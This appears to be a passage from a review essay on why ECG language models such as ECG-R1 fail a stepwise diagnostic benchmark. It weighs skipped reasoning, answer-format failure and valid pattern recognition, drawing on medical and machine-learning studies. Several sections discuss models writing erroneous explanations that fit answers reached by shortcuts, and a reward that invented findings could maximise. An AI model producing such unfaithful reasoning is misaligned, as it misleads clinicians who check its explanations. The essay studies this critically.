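| DeepSeek-V3.2's own solutions | not compared | 17.3% |

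(The answer is the most frequent one in 64 attempts. The error rates leave out steps that Kimi was unsure about.)

After training, the student answered more accurately but made more errors in its explanations, even though its teacher's explanations had fewer errors than the student's original ones. On the 784 questions where the checked solution was right both before and after training, the error rate in the explanations still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found the same order, with error rates of 2.4% for the teacher, 27.4% for the student before training and 40.7% for the student after training. The rates depend heavily on the judge, and Jiang and colleagues are confident in the direction of the change but not its size.

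Training corrected the model's answers to 159 questions, and in 123 of those the right option had been its second most frequent choice before training. A slight change in preference is enough to switch a multiple-choice answer, while the written reasoning contains many separate claims that the answer key doesn't cover.

The effect has limits. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the error rate didn't rise. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved in both respects. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the danger arises when little of the reasoning can be inferred from a short answer, and the student is good enough to copy an expert's manner without the expert's knowledge. ECG diagnosis looks like such a case, because one label stands for several findings.

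One of their checks doesn't fit the pattern-matching view so well. If the trained model selected its answer first and then generated a justification for it, the probability it gave that answer before it began to write should have risen. Instead, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. So explanations can contain many errors and still play some part in producing the answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) studied whether models use medical images. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images: the original, one after reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and one after reinforcement learning on questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions, 100 from each of four collections. It answered each question with the right image, with a plain grey image, and with an image from another question. Image sensitivity is the share of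 answers that changed when the wrong image replaced the right one.

Training with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% and lowered image sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8%. The accuracy gain is well within sampling error for 400 questions, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy held steady while the images came to matter less. The clearest result is on PMC-VQA, which also supplied the training questions. Accuracy there rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, but from 25% to 44% with the wrong one. Much of what the model learned evidently helped it answer from the wording alone.

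Zafar and colleagues go too far in treating every unchanged answer as evidence that the model ignored the image. If the question is whether the liver is normal, "yes" may be right for both images. The same problem affects their finding that, when the image-trained model's response included a claim about what the image showed, its answer stayed the same after the swap 60.9% of the time. The comparison between versions is still useful, because all three faced the same questions and the same swaps. The text-trained model did better on pathology questions with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%), but this could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

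Neither study tested an ECG model, but both make the first view more plausible by showing that training for correct answers can worsen a model's reasoning or its use of the evidence. The wording of the question can't explain ECG-R1's high initial accuracy, though it partly explained the accuracy of the model in the image study. The opening question contains little besides the name of a diagnosis, and a model using that name alone could score only about 55% on PTB-XL. If ECG-R1 uses a shortcut for its initial diagnoses, the shortcut must be in the recording.

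### Reasoning before the diagnosis

If the models learned to skip the findings, one remedy is to make them write the findings down first. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reasoning Before Diagnosis* with a model called CardioThink. It writes separate sections on rhythm, conduction, wave shape and overall impression before it gives its diagnoses.

The model first learned by imitation. ECG-Chat, an earlier ECG language model, wrote analyses in the role of a cardiologist, and another language model, Qwen-Plus, sorted them into the four sections under orders to add nothing new. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward made of two scores. One is the share of five format checks that the reply passes, such as having something written in each section. The other compares the model's list of diagnoses with the correct list:

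2 × diagnoses on both lists / (length of correct list + length of model's list)

If a patient has two conditions and the model names only one, it scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. Neither score depends on whether the findings are true, so four invented sections followed by the correct diagnoses would earn the maximum reward.

Wu and colleagues compared several forms of training on the 23 diagnostic subclasses of PTB-XL. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100:

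| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63.24 |
| Free-form reasoning, then diagnosis | 63.33 |
| Four-part reasoning, then diagnosis | 64.11 |
| Four-part reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 67.03 |

They conclude that explicit reasoning is essential to the model's accuracy, but the table only weakly supports this. Four-part reasoning added less than one point over no reasoning at all. Reinforcement learning added about three more, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same reinforcement learning that gave only its diagnoses, so the reasoning may have contributed little to that gain. CardioThink beats PULSE by 20 points on this task, but the version without reasoning already beats PULSE by 16.

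The reasoning was of middling quality. Three medical experts read a tenth of the test cases and scored the final model at an average of 62.90% for how well its findings matched the true features of the recording. In one case that Wu and colleagues describe, the model had already correctly diagnosed an infarction and a conduction block before reinforcement learning, but its written reasoning cited a prolonged QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave) and missed the conduction problem. Evidently, a model can write its reasoning first and still not base its diagnosis on it.

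ECG-R1 also writes its steps first, so it is a second test of the same remedy. Jin and colleagues went further than Wu and colleagues by rewarding the content of the steps, yet the model's accuracy still collapsed. A defender of the first view could answer that this reward compared the model's text with other text, and that a fair test, which nobody has yet run, would check each finding against the recording during training. The software that Oh and colleagues wrote to build the benchmark could do that checking.

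## Second view: the models failed an unfamiliar answer format

Oh and colleagues changed their explanation of the collapse between the first version of their paper, posted on 17 March 2026, and the revised version, posted on 29 October 2026. In the first version, they called it "a critical flaw" and concluded that the specialist models "have not learned to interpret ECGs through valid clinical reasoning". In the revised version, they describe these models as highly sensitive to the format of the instructions and note that the models often choose the third option, "further findings are required to confirm the diagnosis". On this view, ECG-R1 may be able to tell that a recording shows left bundle branch block and still be marked wrong because it chooses the third option.

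The scores hardly changed between versions. ECG-R1-RL's guided accuracy on PTB-XL was 22.70% in the first version and 22.60% in the revised one. The new explanation comes from a follow-up experiment.

In the revised abstract, Oh and colleagues keep their other main conclusion, that current models "bypass actual visual interpretation". They base this mainly on the grounding questions, which don't include the third option.

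### The Yes-or-No experiment

In the follow-up, Oh and colleagues gave the models the correct findings in stages and asked for a diagnosis, allowing only Yes or No. Once the prompt contained most or all of the findings, ECG-R1-RL answered correctly about 90% of the time. With the third option available, its guided accuracy was about 23%. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference of about 67 percentage points must come from how the researchers asked the question.

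Some replies named the third option even though it was no longer on the list. These made up as much as 18.3% of replies in one condition. The 90% accuracy must come from a different condition, unless it excludes such replies, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. The models evidently still tended to choose the third option after it was removed.

A likely source of this tendency is the system prompt given to every model. Its instruction for incomplete evidence, "further findings are required if only necessary conditions are met", has almost the same wording as the third option. Following the instruction properly would still lead to a Yes or No at the end of a complete chain, because the evidence is sufficient by then, but a model that responded only to the wording would tend to choose the third option at every decision.

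The instruction can't be the whole cause, since the general models received it too and most of them did well. The follow-up also changed how the models received the findings, as well as which answers they could give. Oh and colleagues caution that researchers could attribute the whole gap to a single cause only through a controlled prompt ablation, which changes one element of the prompt at a time.

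### How often the model must have chosen the third option

A short calculation gives an idea of how strong the preference would have to be. Let t be the share of cases in which the model chooses the third option, and let a be its accuracy when it commits to Yes or No. The third option is never correct in the guided question, so

guided accuracy = (1 − t) × a

Suppose that ECG-R1-RL is right 90% of the time when it commits, as in the follow-up experiment. On PTB-XL, this gives

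1 − t = 0.226 / 0.90 ≈ 0.25

The model would therefore have chosen the third option in about 75% of cases. The same calculation gives 74% on MIMIC-IV-ECG.

This assumes that the model is as accurate when it chooses to commit as when the question forces it to, which may not be true. If it commits mainly on easy recordings, a would be higher. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact value of a. If a were 100%, t would be 77%, and if a were 80%, t would be 72%.

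The calculation also helps to explain how a model can score below chance. Random guessing is right about a third of the time and would almost never score as low as 22.60% over 3,084 cases. A model with that score has to favour wrong answers systematically, which it could do by preferring the third option or by swapping Yes and No. ECG-R1-RL's 90% accuracy on the Yes-or-No version makes swapping very unlikely, leaving a preference for the third option as the remaining explanation.

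A model could systematically prefer the third option and still not know the diagnosis. If it chose that option in 55% of cases and guessed between the other two in the rest, it would also score about 22.5%. The low score is therefore good evidence of a preference, but only the follow-up experiment shows that the model could give the right diagnosis when it had to.

The estimates for the other specialists are more speculative. If PULSE and GEM were as accurate when they committed to an answer as on the opening question, PULSE would have chosen the third option in about 58% of the PTB-XL cases and GEM in about 20%.

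### Earlier decisions in the same chains

If ECG-R1 simply liked the third option, it should have done well on the earlier decisions in each chain, where that option is the correct answer. The breakdown by question type that Oh and colleagues published for 73 PTB-XL cases allows a rough check. ECG-R1-RL got 35.7% of all diagnostic decisions right. The published percentages fit a total of 182 decisions, of which 73 must be final ones, so 109 came earlier. Subtracting the correct final decisions from the total gives the following:

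| Model or physician | Earlier decisions correct (answer: third option) | Final decisions correct (answer: Yes or No) |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1-RL | 49 of 109 (45%) | 16 of 73 (22%) |
| GEM | 21 of 109 (19%) | 39 of 73 (53%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 53 of 109 (49%) | 69 of 73 (95%) |
| Physician A | 105 of 109 (96%) | 53 of 73 (73%) |
| Physician B | 103 of 109 (94%) | 65 of 73 (89%) |

The subtraction is valid only if the prompt included the correct preceding answers when the models made the earlier decisions, as it did for guided accuracy. ECG-R1-RL's results on the 74 MIMIC-IV-ECG cases are nearly identical, at 45% and 23%.

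ECG-R1-RL apparently chose the third option in 45% of the decisions where that option was correct and in roughly 75% of those where it was wrong. A fixed preference would produce the same share in both. Gemini-3-Flash chose it about as often as ECG-R1-RL in the earlier decisions, but almost always chose one of the other options at the end. ECG-R1, by contrast, keeps choosing the third option once the evidence is complete.

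One possible explanation is that ECG-R1 copies the earlier answers in its prompt, since language models tend to continue patterns in their input. By the final question, the prompt often contains several earlier decisions, all answered with the third option. The worked example of left bundle branch block has three. If ECG-R1 is copying, its guided accuracy should be much higher on chains with a single finding, which have no earlier decisions to copy. Oh and colleagues don't report this comparison.

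Copying would fit the second view, since a model could copy no matter how well it reads ECGs. It would also mean that the model's output depended more on the form of the earlier answers than on the findings beside them.

The physicians' results are another reason not to read too much into a drop in accuracy. Physician A, a general practitioner, got 86.30% of the PTB-XL cases right on the opening question but only 72.60% of the final decisions, a fall of ten cases out of 73. They got nearly all the earlier decisions right, so a habit of holding out for more evidence may explain much of the fall. The fall doesn't show that the physician had never learned to reason from findings. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, Physician A improved from 81.08% to 89.19%, and Physician B, an internal medicine specialist, improved on both archives.

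Oh and colleagues list a guided accuracy for each physician, but they also write that neither had access to the reference reasoning paths. This makes the comparison less certain, because it is unclear how the physicians received the correct steps before the final decision.

### Before and after specialist training

If the format is the problem, the next question is why it defeated ECG-R1 and not the general models. Jin and colleagues took the language model and image encoder of ECG-R1 from Qwen3-VL-8B and added a separate encoder for the raw signal. The PTB-XL scores at each stage show when the collapse arose:

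| Stage | Initial accuracy | Guided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.70% | 87.48% |
| ECG-R1 after supervised training | 85.38% | 21.60% |
| ECG-R1 after reinforcement learning | 85.86% | 22.60% |

All of the roughly 66-point fall in guided accuracy had happened by the end of the supervised stage. In that stage, Jin and colleagues trained the model for one pass through the data. They left the encoders unchanged and adjusted the language model and the layers that connect it to the encoders. The language model interprets questions and selects answers, so the training changed the component that the guided question depends on most.

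The missing raw signal is unlikely to explain the drop. The benchmark gave ECG-R1 an image without the signal, but Jin and colleagues had randomly withheld either the image or the signal during both stages of training. ECG-R1 also scored 85.86% on the opening question from the image alone.

Oh and colleagues tested the "Instruct" release of Qwen3-VL-8B, which its developers had tuned to follow instructions. Jin and colleagues say only that they started from Qwen3-VL-8B, and the comparison would be less exact if they used a different release. We can't make a similar comparison for the other specialist models, because Oh and colleagues didn't test the LLaVA models that PULSE and GEM came from.

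Jin and colleagues trained ECG-R1 to reply in a fixed form, first with examples they wrote and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model earned one point for any reply whose reasoning section wasn't empty, up to one more for the right diagnoses, and the rest of its reward for naming the expected evidence. It earned nothing for picking from a list of options or for recognising when it should wait for more evidence.

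### How narrow training weakens instruction following

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data, can make a model worse at following instructions, even on subjects the new data don't cover. The penalty that training tries to reduce helps to explain why. When every target reply has the same form, any adjustment that makes that form more likely lowers the penalty on every example, while an adjustment that captures a sign of left bundle branch block helps only with the recordings that show it. Training therefore strongly favors learning the form, and the penalty has no term for preserving the model's ability to answer in other forms.

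*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) calls this effect format specialization. Format here includes language, length, style, punctuation and capitalization. The researchers fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one statement follows from another. They then gave it trivia questions, with one solved example in the prompt to show the expected answer format. After only 300 training steps, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False".

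In such a case, a low score is weak evidence of what the model has forgotten, because "True" is wrong for a trivia question whether or not the model could have produced the right name. *InstructReplay* (2026) separates lost knowledge from format errors more directly. The researchers fine-tuned three instruction-following models on 9,600 factual questions and answers from two subject areas, training each model on one area at a time, and then tested the models on five general benchmarks. Four of these require the model to write out its answer, and scores on them fell by 35 points on average. The fifth, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test that the researchers scored by the probability the model assigned to each option, so the model didn't have to write anything. Scores on it stayed within three points of the original in every setting.

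The researchers suggest that the models had learned to give short answers. The new training answers averaged about 30 tokens (word-pieces), compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers had shortened most tended to lose the most accuracy. The comparison between the five benchmarks is imperfect because they differ in material as well as scoring. But it shows that a model can do far worse on written answers while much of its knowledge remains accessible in another way.

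This supports the second view in general terms, though ECG-R1 differs from these models in two ways. First, it kept some ability to answer multiple-choice questions, choosing the right criterion about 85% of the time in the same long exchanges. It did far worse on questions about time segments and measured values, but those also test how well it reads the recording.

The other difference is that ECG-R1 does not appear to fall back on the answers it practised, as the model in the 2022 experiment did. All the examples that Jin and colleagues wrote end in a diagnosis, so a model that fell back on them should give a diagnosis too readily. ECG-R1 appears to do the opposite. Format specialization can explain why it handles an unfamiliar question badly, but not why it settles on the third option. That needs another explanation, such as the wording of the system prompt or copying from earlier answers.

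Some evidence also suggests that well-trained models depend less on a familiar format. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned versions of a model saved at different points in its pre-training, the long initial training on general text. It then tested each version in the format used for fine-tuning, in a bare input-and-output format, and with written instructions. Matching the fine-tuning format was crucial for the early versions, but it mattered less with more pre-training, as the models became better at following instructions. Qwen3-VL-8B had completed its pre-training long before it became ECG-R1, so it should probably cope fairly well with a new format. This makes the size of the collapse a little surprising if the second view is right.

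### An ECG model that reportedly kept its general abilities

Specialist training doesn't always have this effect. In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) built a model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that answers questions about the heart from a raw ECG signal. They checked for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training, by asking it general questions unrelated to the heart, without an ECG. It behaved much like the original Llama model, and they report "no apparent catastrophic forgetting".

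Two features of the training may have helped. Selivanov and colleagues left the original language model unchanged and trained a small addition to some of its layers, using a method called LoRA. If W is a table of the model's original numbers, the adapted model uses

W + B × A

where B and A are much narrower tables and the only part of this sum that training can alter. They chose this method partly to reduce the risk of forgetting. It doesn't rule forgetting out, because the addition affects every reply the model gives, including replies that have nothing to do with ECGs.

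The other feature is the variety of the training set, which contained about 5.8 million examples. These included open questions with answers of several sentences, questions with step-by-step reasoning, and questions about whether one finding is present, which of several is present, or which findings apply. A model trained on this mixture can't lower its penalty much by learning a single form of reply.

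ECG-LLM also handled a two-part exchange somewhat like the guided question. In tests on 5,442 recordings, it first answered a question about the heart in its own words and then had to give a final "yes" or "no". For thickening of the left ventricular wall, its final answers were right 91.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored about 80.5%. When Selivanov and colleagues asked for a diagnosis without supplying an ECG, the model declined and requested the recording. So a specialist model can learn to ask for missing information that it needs.

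ECG-LLM has limits as a counterexample. The check for forgetting was qualitative, with no scores from before and after training, and good answers to general questions don't show that a model can handle an unfamiliar set of options. Its training also included yes-or-no questions. Oh and colleagues didn't include ECG-LLM in their benchmark, so we don't know whether its accuracy would collapse too. Still, the model makes it harder to blame specialist training in general. If training caused ECG-R1's problem, the cause was probably the method or data Jin and colleagues used.

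### Repeating the first answer would score almost as well

The main objection to the second view is that 90% accuracy on Yes-or-No questions doesn't show that ECG-R1 used the findings. The model still had the recording, and its initial accuracy on PTB-XL was 85.86%, so it would have scored only about four points lower if it had ignored every supplied step and repeated its first answer.

The cases that the model first got wrong are more informative. On PTB-XL, it initially got about 436 of the 3,084 cases wrong. At 90% accuracy, it would still get about 308 wrong, so supplying the findings would have reduced errors by a net 128 or so, or 29% of the original errors. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, where its initial accuracy was 80.41%, reaching 90% would be a net reduction of about half. A model that fully used the correct findings should fix nearly all of its original errors. Hulu-Med 32B made only about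 22 errors on PTB-XL after reading the supplied reasoning, even with the third option available.

These are net figures, so they could hide a larger effect. The findings may have corrected many wrong answers while the longer prompt made some right answers wrong. Reporting results separately for cases the model initially got right and those it initially got wrong would show whether this happened.

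An increase in accuracy as the model received more findings wouldn't settle the question either. When the model has only a few findings, the system prompt encourages it to reply that it needs more, and that reply can't count as a correct Yes or No. Such replies may become rarer as findings accumulate, which would raise accuracy even if the model's underlying diagnosis never changed.

The follow-up experiment weakens the argument for the first view, which relied on the model being much less accurate with correct findings than without them. Accuracy with correct findings was 90% rather than 22.60%, so the scores are now consistent with a model that bases its diagnoses on findings. For example, if a model got all its findings right in half the cases, and was 90% accurate in those and 82% accurate in the rest, its initial accuracy would be 86%. But a model that never used findings could produce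 the same scores. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to supply findings that contradict the model's first answer and see whether the answer changes.

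## Third view: diagnosis without stated steps can be sound

ECG-R1's diagnoses could still be good even if that experiment showed that the findings in its prompt don't affect them. On the third view, a specialist model may well go straight from the recording to the diagnosis, but this is a legitimate way to diagnose, and a step-by-step examination is the wrong test of it. The best argument for this view is that experienced doctors often work in much the same way.

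### Recognition in human diagnosis

Dual-process theory, the dominant psychological account of diagnosis, distinguishes two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic. A doctor using it recognises left bundle branch block because the ECG tracing looks like others they have seen. System 2 is slow and deliberate. A doctor using it applies formal rules, such as a list of criteria.

Researchers disagree about how System 1 and System 2 fit together. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) argue that both systems draw on the same knowledge, that diagnosis always starts with recognition, and that analysis mostly confirms the result once a doctor has enough experience. On their account, experts do better than novices because they have seen thousands of cases, not because they reason better in general. They reject the view,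 common in emergency medicine, that System 1 produces most of the errors and System 2 corrects them, which would imply that doctors should slow down and distrust their first impressions.

In *The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) showed physicians ECGs for between 175 milliseconds and one second. The physicians recognised 67% of the abnormal tracings as abnormal, in far too little time to measure an interval. In a second study, where physicians had up to 20 seconds, Pelaccia and colleagues report that longer viewing led to slightly more abnormalities caught but also more false alarms. Overall accuracy was therefore nearly constant from 5 to 20 seconds, whereas it should have risen if slow thinking corrected fast thinking.

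Following a set procedure doesn't seem to help much either. In *Electrocardiographic Interpretation Skills of Cardiology Residents*, Sibbald, Davies and colleagues (2014) had 29 trainee cardiologists interpret 10 ECGs with a standard analytic framework and 10 in their own way. They got 59% of the diagnoses right with the framework and 58% without it. Both scores were low, and the trainees missed 36% of the potentially life-threatening diagnoses.

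Fast recognition can still depend on the right evidence. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (2025) found that experts read ECGs faster than novices but look longer at the leads that matter for the diagnosis. They were also more accurate, by a median of about 35 percentage points. These experts were doing more than glancing at the overall shape, although looking at a lead doesn't prove that it decided the diagnosis.

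### Teaching beginners to read ECGs

Several experiments have compared recognition with analysis by teaching ECG diagnosis to people who had never done it. In *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning* (1999), Norman, Brooks and colleagues told one group of psychology students to collect all the features and then apply rules to reach a diagnosis. Another group tried to diagnose first and then looked for supporting features. With the ECG in view throughout, the first group got 49.4% right and the second 61.9%.

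The second group used both methods, so the result doesn't show what recognition can do alone. Ark (2005), in *The pedagogical value of adopting multifaceted approaches to diagnostic reasoning*, includes an experiment with Lee Brooks and Kevin Eva that separated them. They taught 48 psychology students ten categories of ECG, including normal, using a list of key features and four examples for each. Twelve students received each kind of instruction. The test had 20 ECGs, ten from the training session and ten new ones:

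| Instruction | Familiar ECGs | New ECGs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the resemblance to earlier ECGs | 48.3% | 34.2% | 41.3% |
| List every feature, then diagnose | 48.3% | 35.8% | 42.1% |
| List features and trust resemblance | 67.5% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| List features, knowing that some practice ECGs came from training | 64.2% | 42.5% | 53.3% |

Students who used recognition alone did about as well as those who used analysis alone, and both groups that combined the two did better. When the students who had relied on resemblance went through the ECGs again and listed features, their score rose from 41.3% to 50.4%.

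The features the students listed suggest why analysis alone did poorly. For each ECG, students who only listed features found 1.39 that were present and pointed to the right diagnosis, almost the same as the 1.37 found by those told to use both methods. But the students who only listed features also reported 2.21 that weren't there, compared with 0.87 for those using both methods. Having a diagnosis in mind apparently helped students avoid seeing things that weren't on the tracing.

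In a second experiment, Ark taught eight categories to another 48 students and compared the combined instruction with no instruction. The students told to combine the methods got 71% right and the others 61%. Scores did not differ significantly between a test on the same day and one a week later. The groups in both experiments were small, and the significance tests appear to treat each answer, rather than each student, as a separate observation, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

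These results support the claim that recognition can be as good as analysis, at least for beginners. But they don't make the collapse in ECG-R1's accuracy look normal. The students who listed features worked from their own findings, many of them wrong, whereas the guided question supplies only correct findings. None of these experiments gave people a complete set of correct findings and saw their accuracy fall.

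Evidence also suggests that explicit steps help experts check a diagnosis they have already made. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013), 15 cardiology fellows interpreted 12 difficult ECGs, then rechecked six without a checklist and the other six with one. Rechecking removed a net 3 of 148 errors (about 2%) without the checklist and 26 of 134 (about 19%) with it. The two sets contained different ECGs, and the checklist always came last, so practice may explain part of the gain.

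Oh and colleagues concede part of the third view when they note that doctors may stop at one unmistakable finding. They therefore describe their scores as measures of structured verification, to be read alongside ordinary diagnostic accuracy. They also plan a version that gives more weight to decisive findings and lets a model stop early.

This concession is a good reason not to worry too much about low completion, but it doesn't explain low guided accuracy. A doctor who takes such a shortcut says Yes too early, whereas ECG-R1 apparently makes the opposite mistake and requests further findings when it already has them all.

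### Diagnoses that textbooks can't make from an ECG

The case for direct patterns is stronger where there are no steps to skip. Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after contraction) / volume when full

If a ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after contracting, its ejection fraction is 70/120, or about 58%. A low value means the heart pumps weakly. Doctors usually measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and textbooks give no ECG criteria for it.

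In *Screening for Cardiac Contractile Dysfunction Using an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on ECGs from 44,959 patients, each paired with an ejection fraction from an echocardiogram. Because the correct answers came from echocardiograms, the network had no human ECG reasoning to imitate. On 52,870 other patients, it detected 86.3% of those with an ejection fraction of 35% or less and correctly classified 85.7% of the rest.

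Some of the network's apparent false positives may have been early detections. Among patients whose echocardiogram showed no weakness, those the network had flagged were about four times as likely to develop it later as those it had not. This suggests the network had found a real sign of disease, although a feature that only marked sicker patients could have a similar effect.

The EAGLE trial then tested the network in primary care patients without known heart failure. It randomised care teams to receive the network's results or not. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that a positive result triggered an email suggesting that the clinician consider an echocardiogram. The email didn't list findings on the tracing for the clinician to check, and the clinician decided whether to order the test.

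Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) reported the results for 22,641 patients in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. Within 90 days, clinicians newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction (here 50% or less) in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the AI results and 1.6% of the others, a difference of about five diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

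According to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, the two groups had similar numbers of echocardiograms overall, but the clinicians who saw the results ordered more echocardiograms for patients with a positive result. Diagnosis also improved in a later randomised trial on hospital wards, mainly through more referrals to cardiologists. Neither trial was designed to show whether patients lived longer or felt better.

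Language models can learn such patterns too. ECG-LLM, Selivanov and colleagues' question-answering model, detected 86% of patients with at least moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the left ventricle. Of its positive answers, 55% were correct, though only 5.3% of the recordings came from such patients. It did less well on ejection fractions of 45% or less, where it detected 78% of cases and only 42% of its positive answers were correct. Its accuracy on that task was 77.4%, below the 82.3% it could have scored by always answering "no". It detected just 5% of cases of pulmonary valve leakage. For some conditions, an ECG evidently contains usable signs that textbooks don't cover, but a model can't recover everything about the heart from it.

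This argument applies to some of the benchmark's diagnoses more than others. Thickening of the left ventricle and infarction are conditions of the heart muscle, so a scan can show that the textbook ECG criteria were wrong about a patient. A model that had learned a better sign could be right in such cases. But first-degree AV block is defined by a PR interval that is too long, so no other sign could be more accurate than measuring the interval. A model might recognise the block without stating the interval, but it has to detect something equivalent to be reliably right.

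### Looking inside ECG classifiers

A model may use clinical findings internally even if its output never mentions them. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification Reveals Learned Features Similar to Diagnostic Criteria* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) looks for such findings in a network that other researchers had trained. It uses attribution methods, which score every point on a recording by how far it pushed the network towards or away from a diagnosis. It then averages the scores by diagnosis, by lead and over the course of a heartbeat.

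For atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder in which normal P waves disappear, visible P waves counted clearly against the diagnosis. For left bundle branch block, T waves pointing in the same direction as the QRS complex counted against it, as a cardiologist would expect. The high-scoring leads also matched clinical recommendations, and results were similar on two public archives. This is some evidence that training on labels alone can produce features close to textbook criteria.

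Attribution has a serious limit, however. A high score on the QRS complex shows that this part of the signal affected the output, but not whether the network responded to its width, its height or electrical noise on top of it. Bender and colleagues also analysed only two conditions in detail, both with well-known signs to look for.

Van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem in *Improving explainability of deep neural network-based electrocardiogram interpretation using variational auto-encoders*. They trained a network to compress each ECG into 21 numbers from which it could approximately redraw the heartbeat. By changing one number and redrawing the beat, researchers can see which aspect of its shape that number controls. Simpler models that used the 21 numbers to make diagnoses performed about as well as conventional networks. But the explanation applies to the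 new system and doesn't show that an existing network, let alone ECG-R1, uses the same features.

Both studies examined classifiers rather than language models. They make it plausible that ECG-R1 has an internal representation of something like QRS duration, which its training never connected to the words "QRS duration" in a prompt, but nobody has shown that it has one.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

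In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends relying on accurate systems whose answers no one can explain. He points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They could see that aspirin worked, and prescribed it for most of a century before anyone understood how. Medical theories have also often been plausible but wrong, so a convincing explanation is weaker evidence for a treatment than a good trial. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, a system's demonstrated accuracy at a specific task can matter more than whether anyone can explain its answers.

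Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar practical conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They doubt that existing explanation methods can show whether an individual decision is right. People who see a heat map over an image tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used. The researchers recommend validating models thoroughly, including on data from other sources, rather than relying on such explanations.

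The usual reply is that accuracy is an average, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. A model that is right 86% of the time is wrong for about one patient in seven, and a bare "Yes" doesn't help the doctor tell which. It would help if the model also stated a QRS duration, such as 140 ms, because the doctor could check it by measuring.

Whether this reply works depends on how well doctors can use the explanation. Let a be the model's accuracy on a yes-or-no diagnosis. Suppose the doctor overturns a share c of its wrong answers after reading the explanation, and a share w of its right answers by mistake. Then

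accuracy after checking = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Checking improves on the model alone only if the doctor corrects more wrong answers than they overturn correct ones, which means (1 − a) × c must be greater than a × w. If a is 86% and the doctor catches half of the errors, checking helps only if they overturn fewer than about 8% of the correct answers.

An explanation may be equally convincing whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, as one might expect if the model writes it to fit the diagnosis. Then c equals w, and checking changes accuracy by c × (1 − 2a), which is negative for any model that is right more than half the time. If the doctor overturns 10% of right and wrong answers alike, accuracy falls from 86% to 78.8%. So the reply to London succeeds only if explanations tend to be less convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

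In EAGLE, a clinician who received a positive result could order an echocardiogram to see whether the network was right, instead of relying on an explanation. London's argument is strongest in cases like this. An ECG diagnosis of left bundle branch block has no equivalent scan, so clinicians have to check it by looking for the findings on the tracing.

### Models that promise explanations

The third view is an awkward defence of the specialist models, because their developers offer explanations as a reason to use them. Lan and colleagues built GEM to tie its diagnoses to measured features, and Jin and colleagues rewarded ECG-R1 for naming evidence at every step. Oh and colleagues say doctors have been slow to adopt conventional ECG classifiers partly because a label alone is not enough for them. They describe the move to language models as an attempt to fill this gap. If only accuracy mattered,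 a conventional classifier could provide it without an explanation that might mislead.

Checking the explanations would also help only if they were true. On the benchmark, ECG-R1 usually picked the wrong time segment and the wrong range of values. If its written reports contain errors at a similar rate, a doctor who compares them with the tracing will often find a mistake in the explanation of a correct diagnosis. This raises w in the formula and makes a good diagnosis look unreliable.

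PULSE and ECG-R1 do not yet have the kind of evidence that London's argument requires. Their high initial accuracy on the benchmark was measured on records from archives that also supplied training data. This is far weaker evidence than a trial like EAGLE or even a test at new hospitals.

Even with such evidence, the defence would cover only the use tested in the trial. EAGLE's network received a recording and returned a result, and clinicians could not discuss the result with it. A doctor can tell a language model that the QRS complex lasts 140 ms and the lateral R waves are notched, and ask whether this is left bundle branch block. This is close to the guided question, so a model that answers the guided question badly has a practical fault, even if the pattern behind its first answer is sound.

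## Do the answers come from the recording or from the supplied text?

A model facing the guided question has both the recording and the correct reasoning in front of it, and its answer could come from either. To separate the two, Oh and colleagues changed the recording and left the questions alone. In one control they withheld the ECG. In the other they swapped it for an unrelated ECG from a case with a different diagnosis. They ran both controls on GEM, ECG-R1-RL and Gemini-3-Flash, with these results on PTB-XL:

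| Model | Question | Correct ECG | No ECG | Unrelated ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Initial | 84.40% | 55.35% | 54.90% |
| ECG-R1-RL | Initial | 85.86% | 50.06% | 54.15% |
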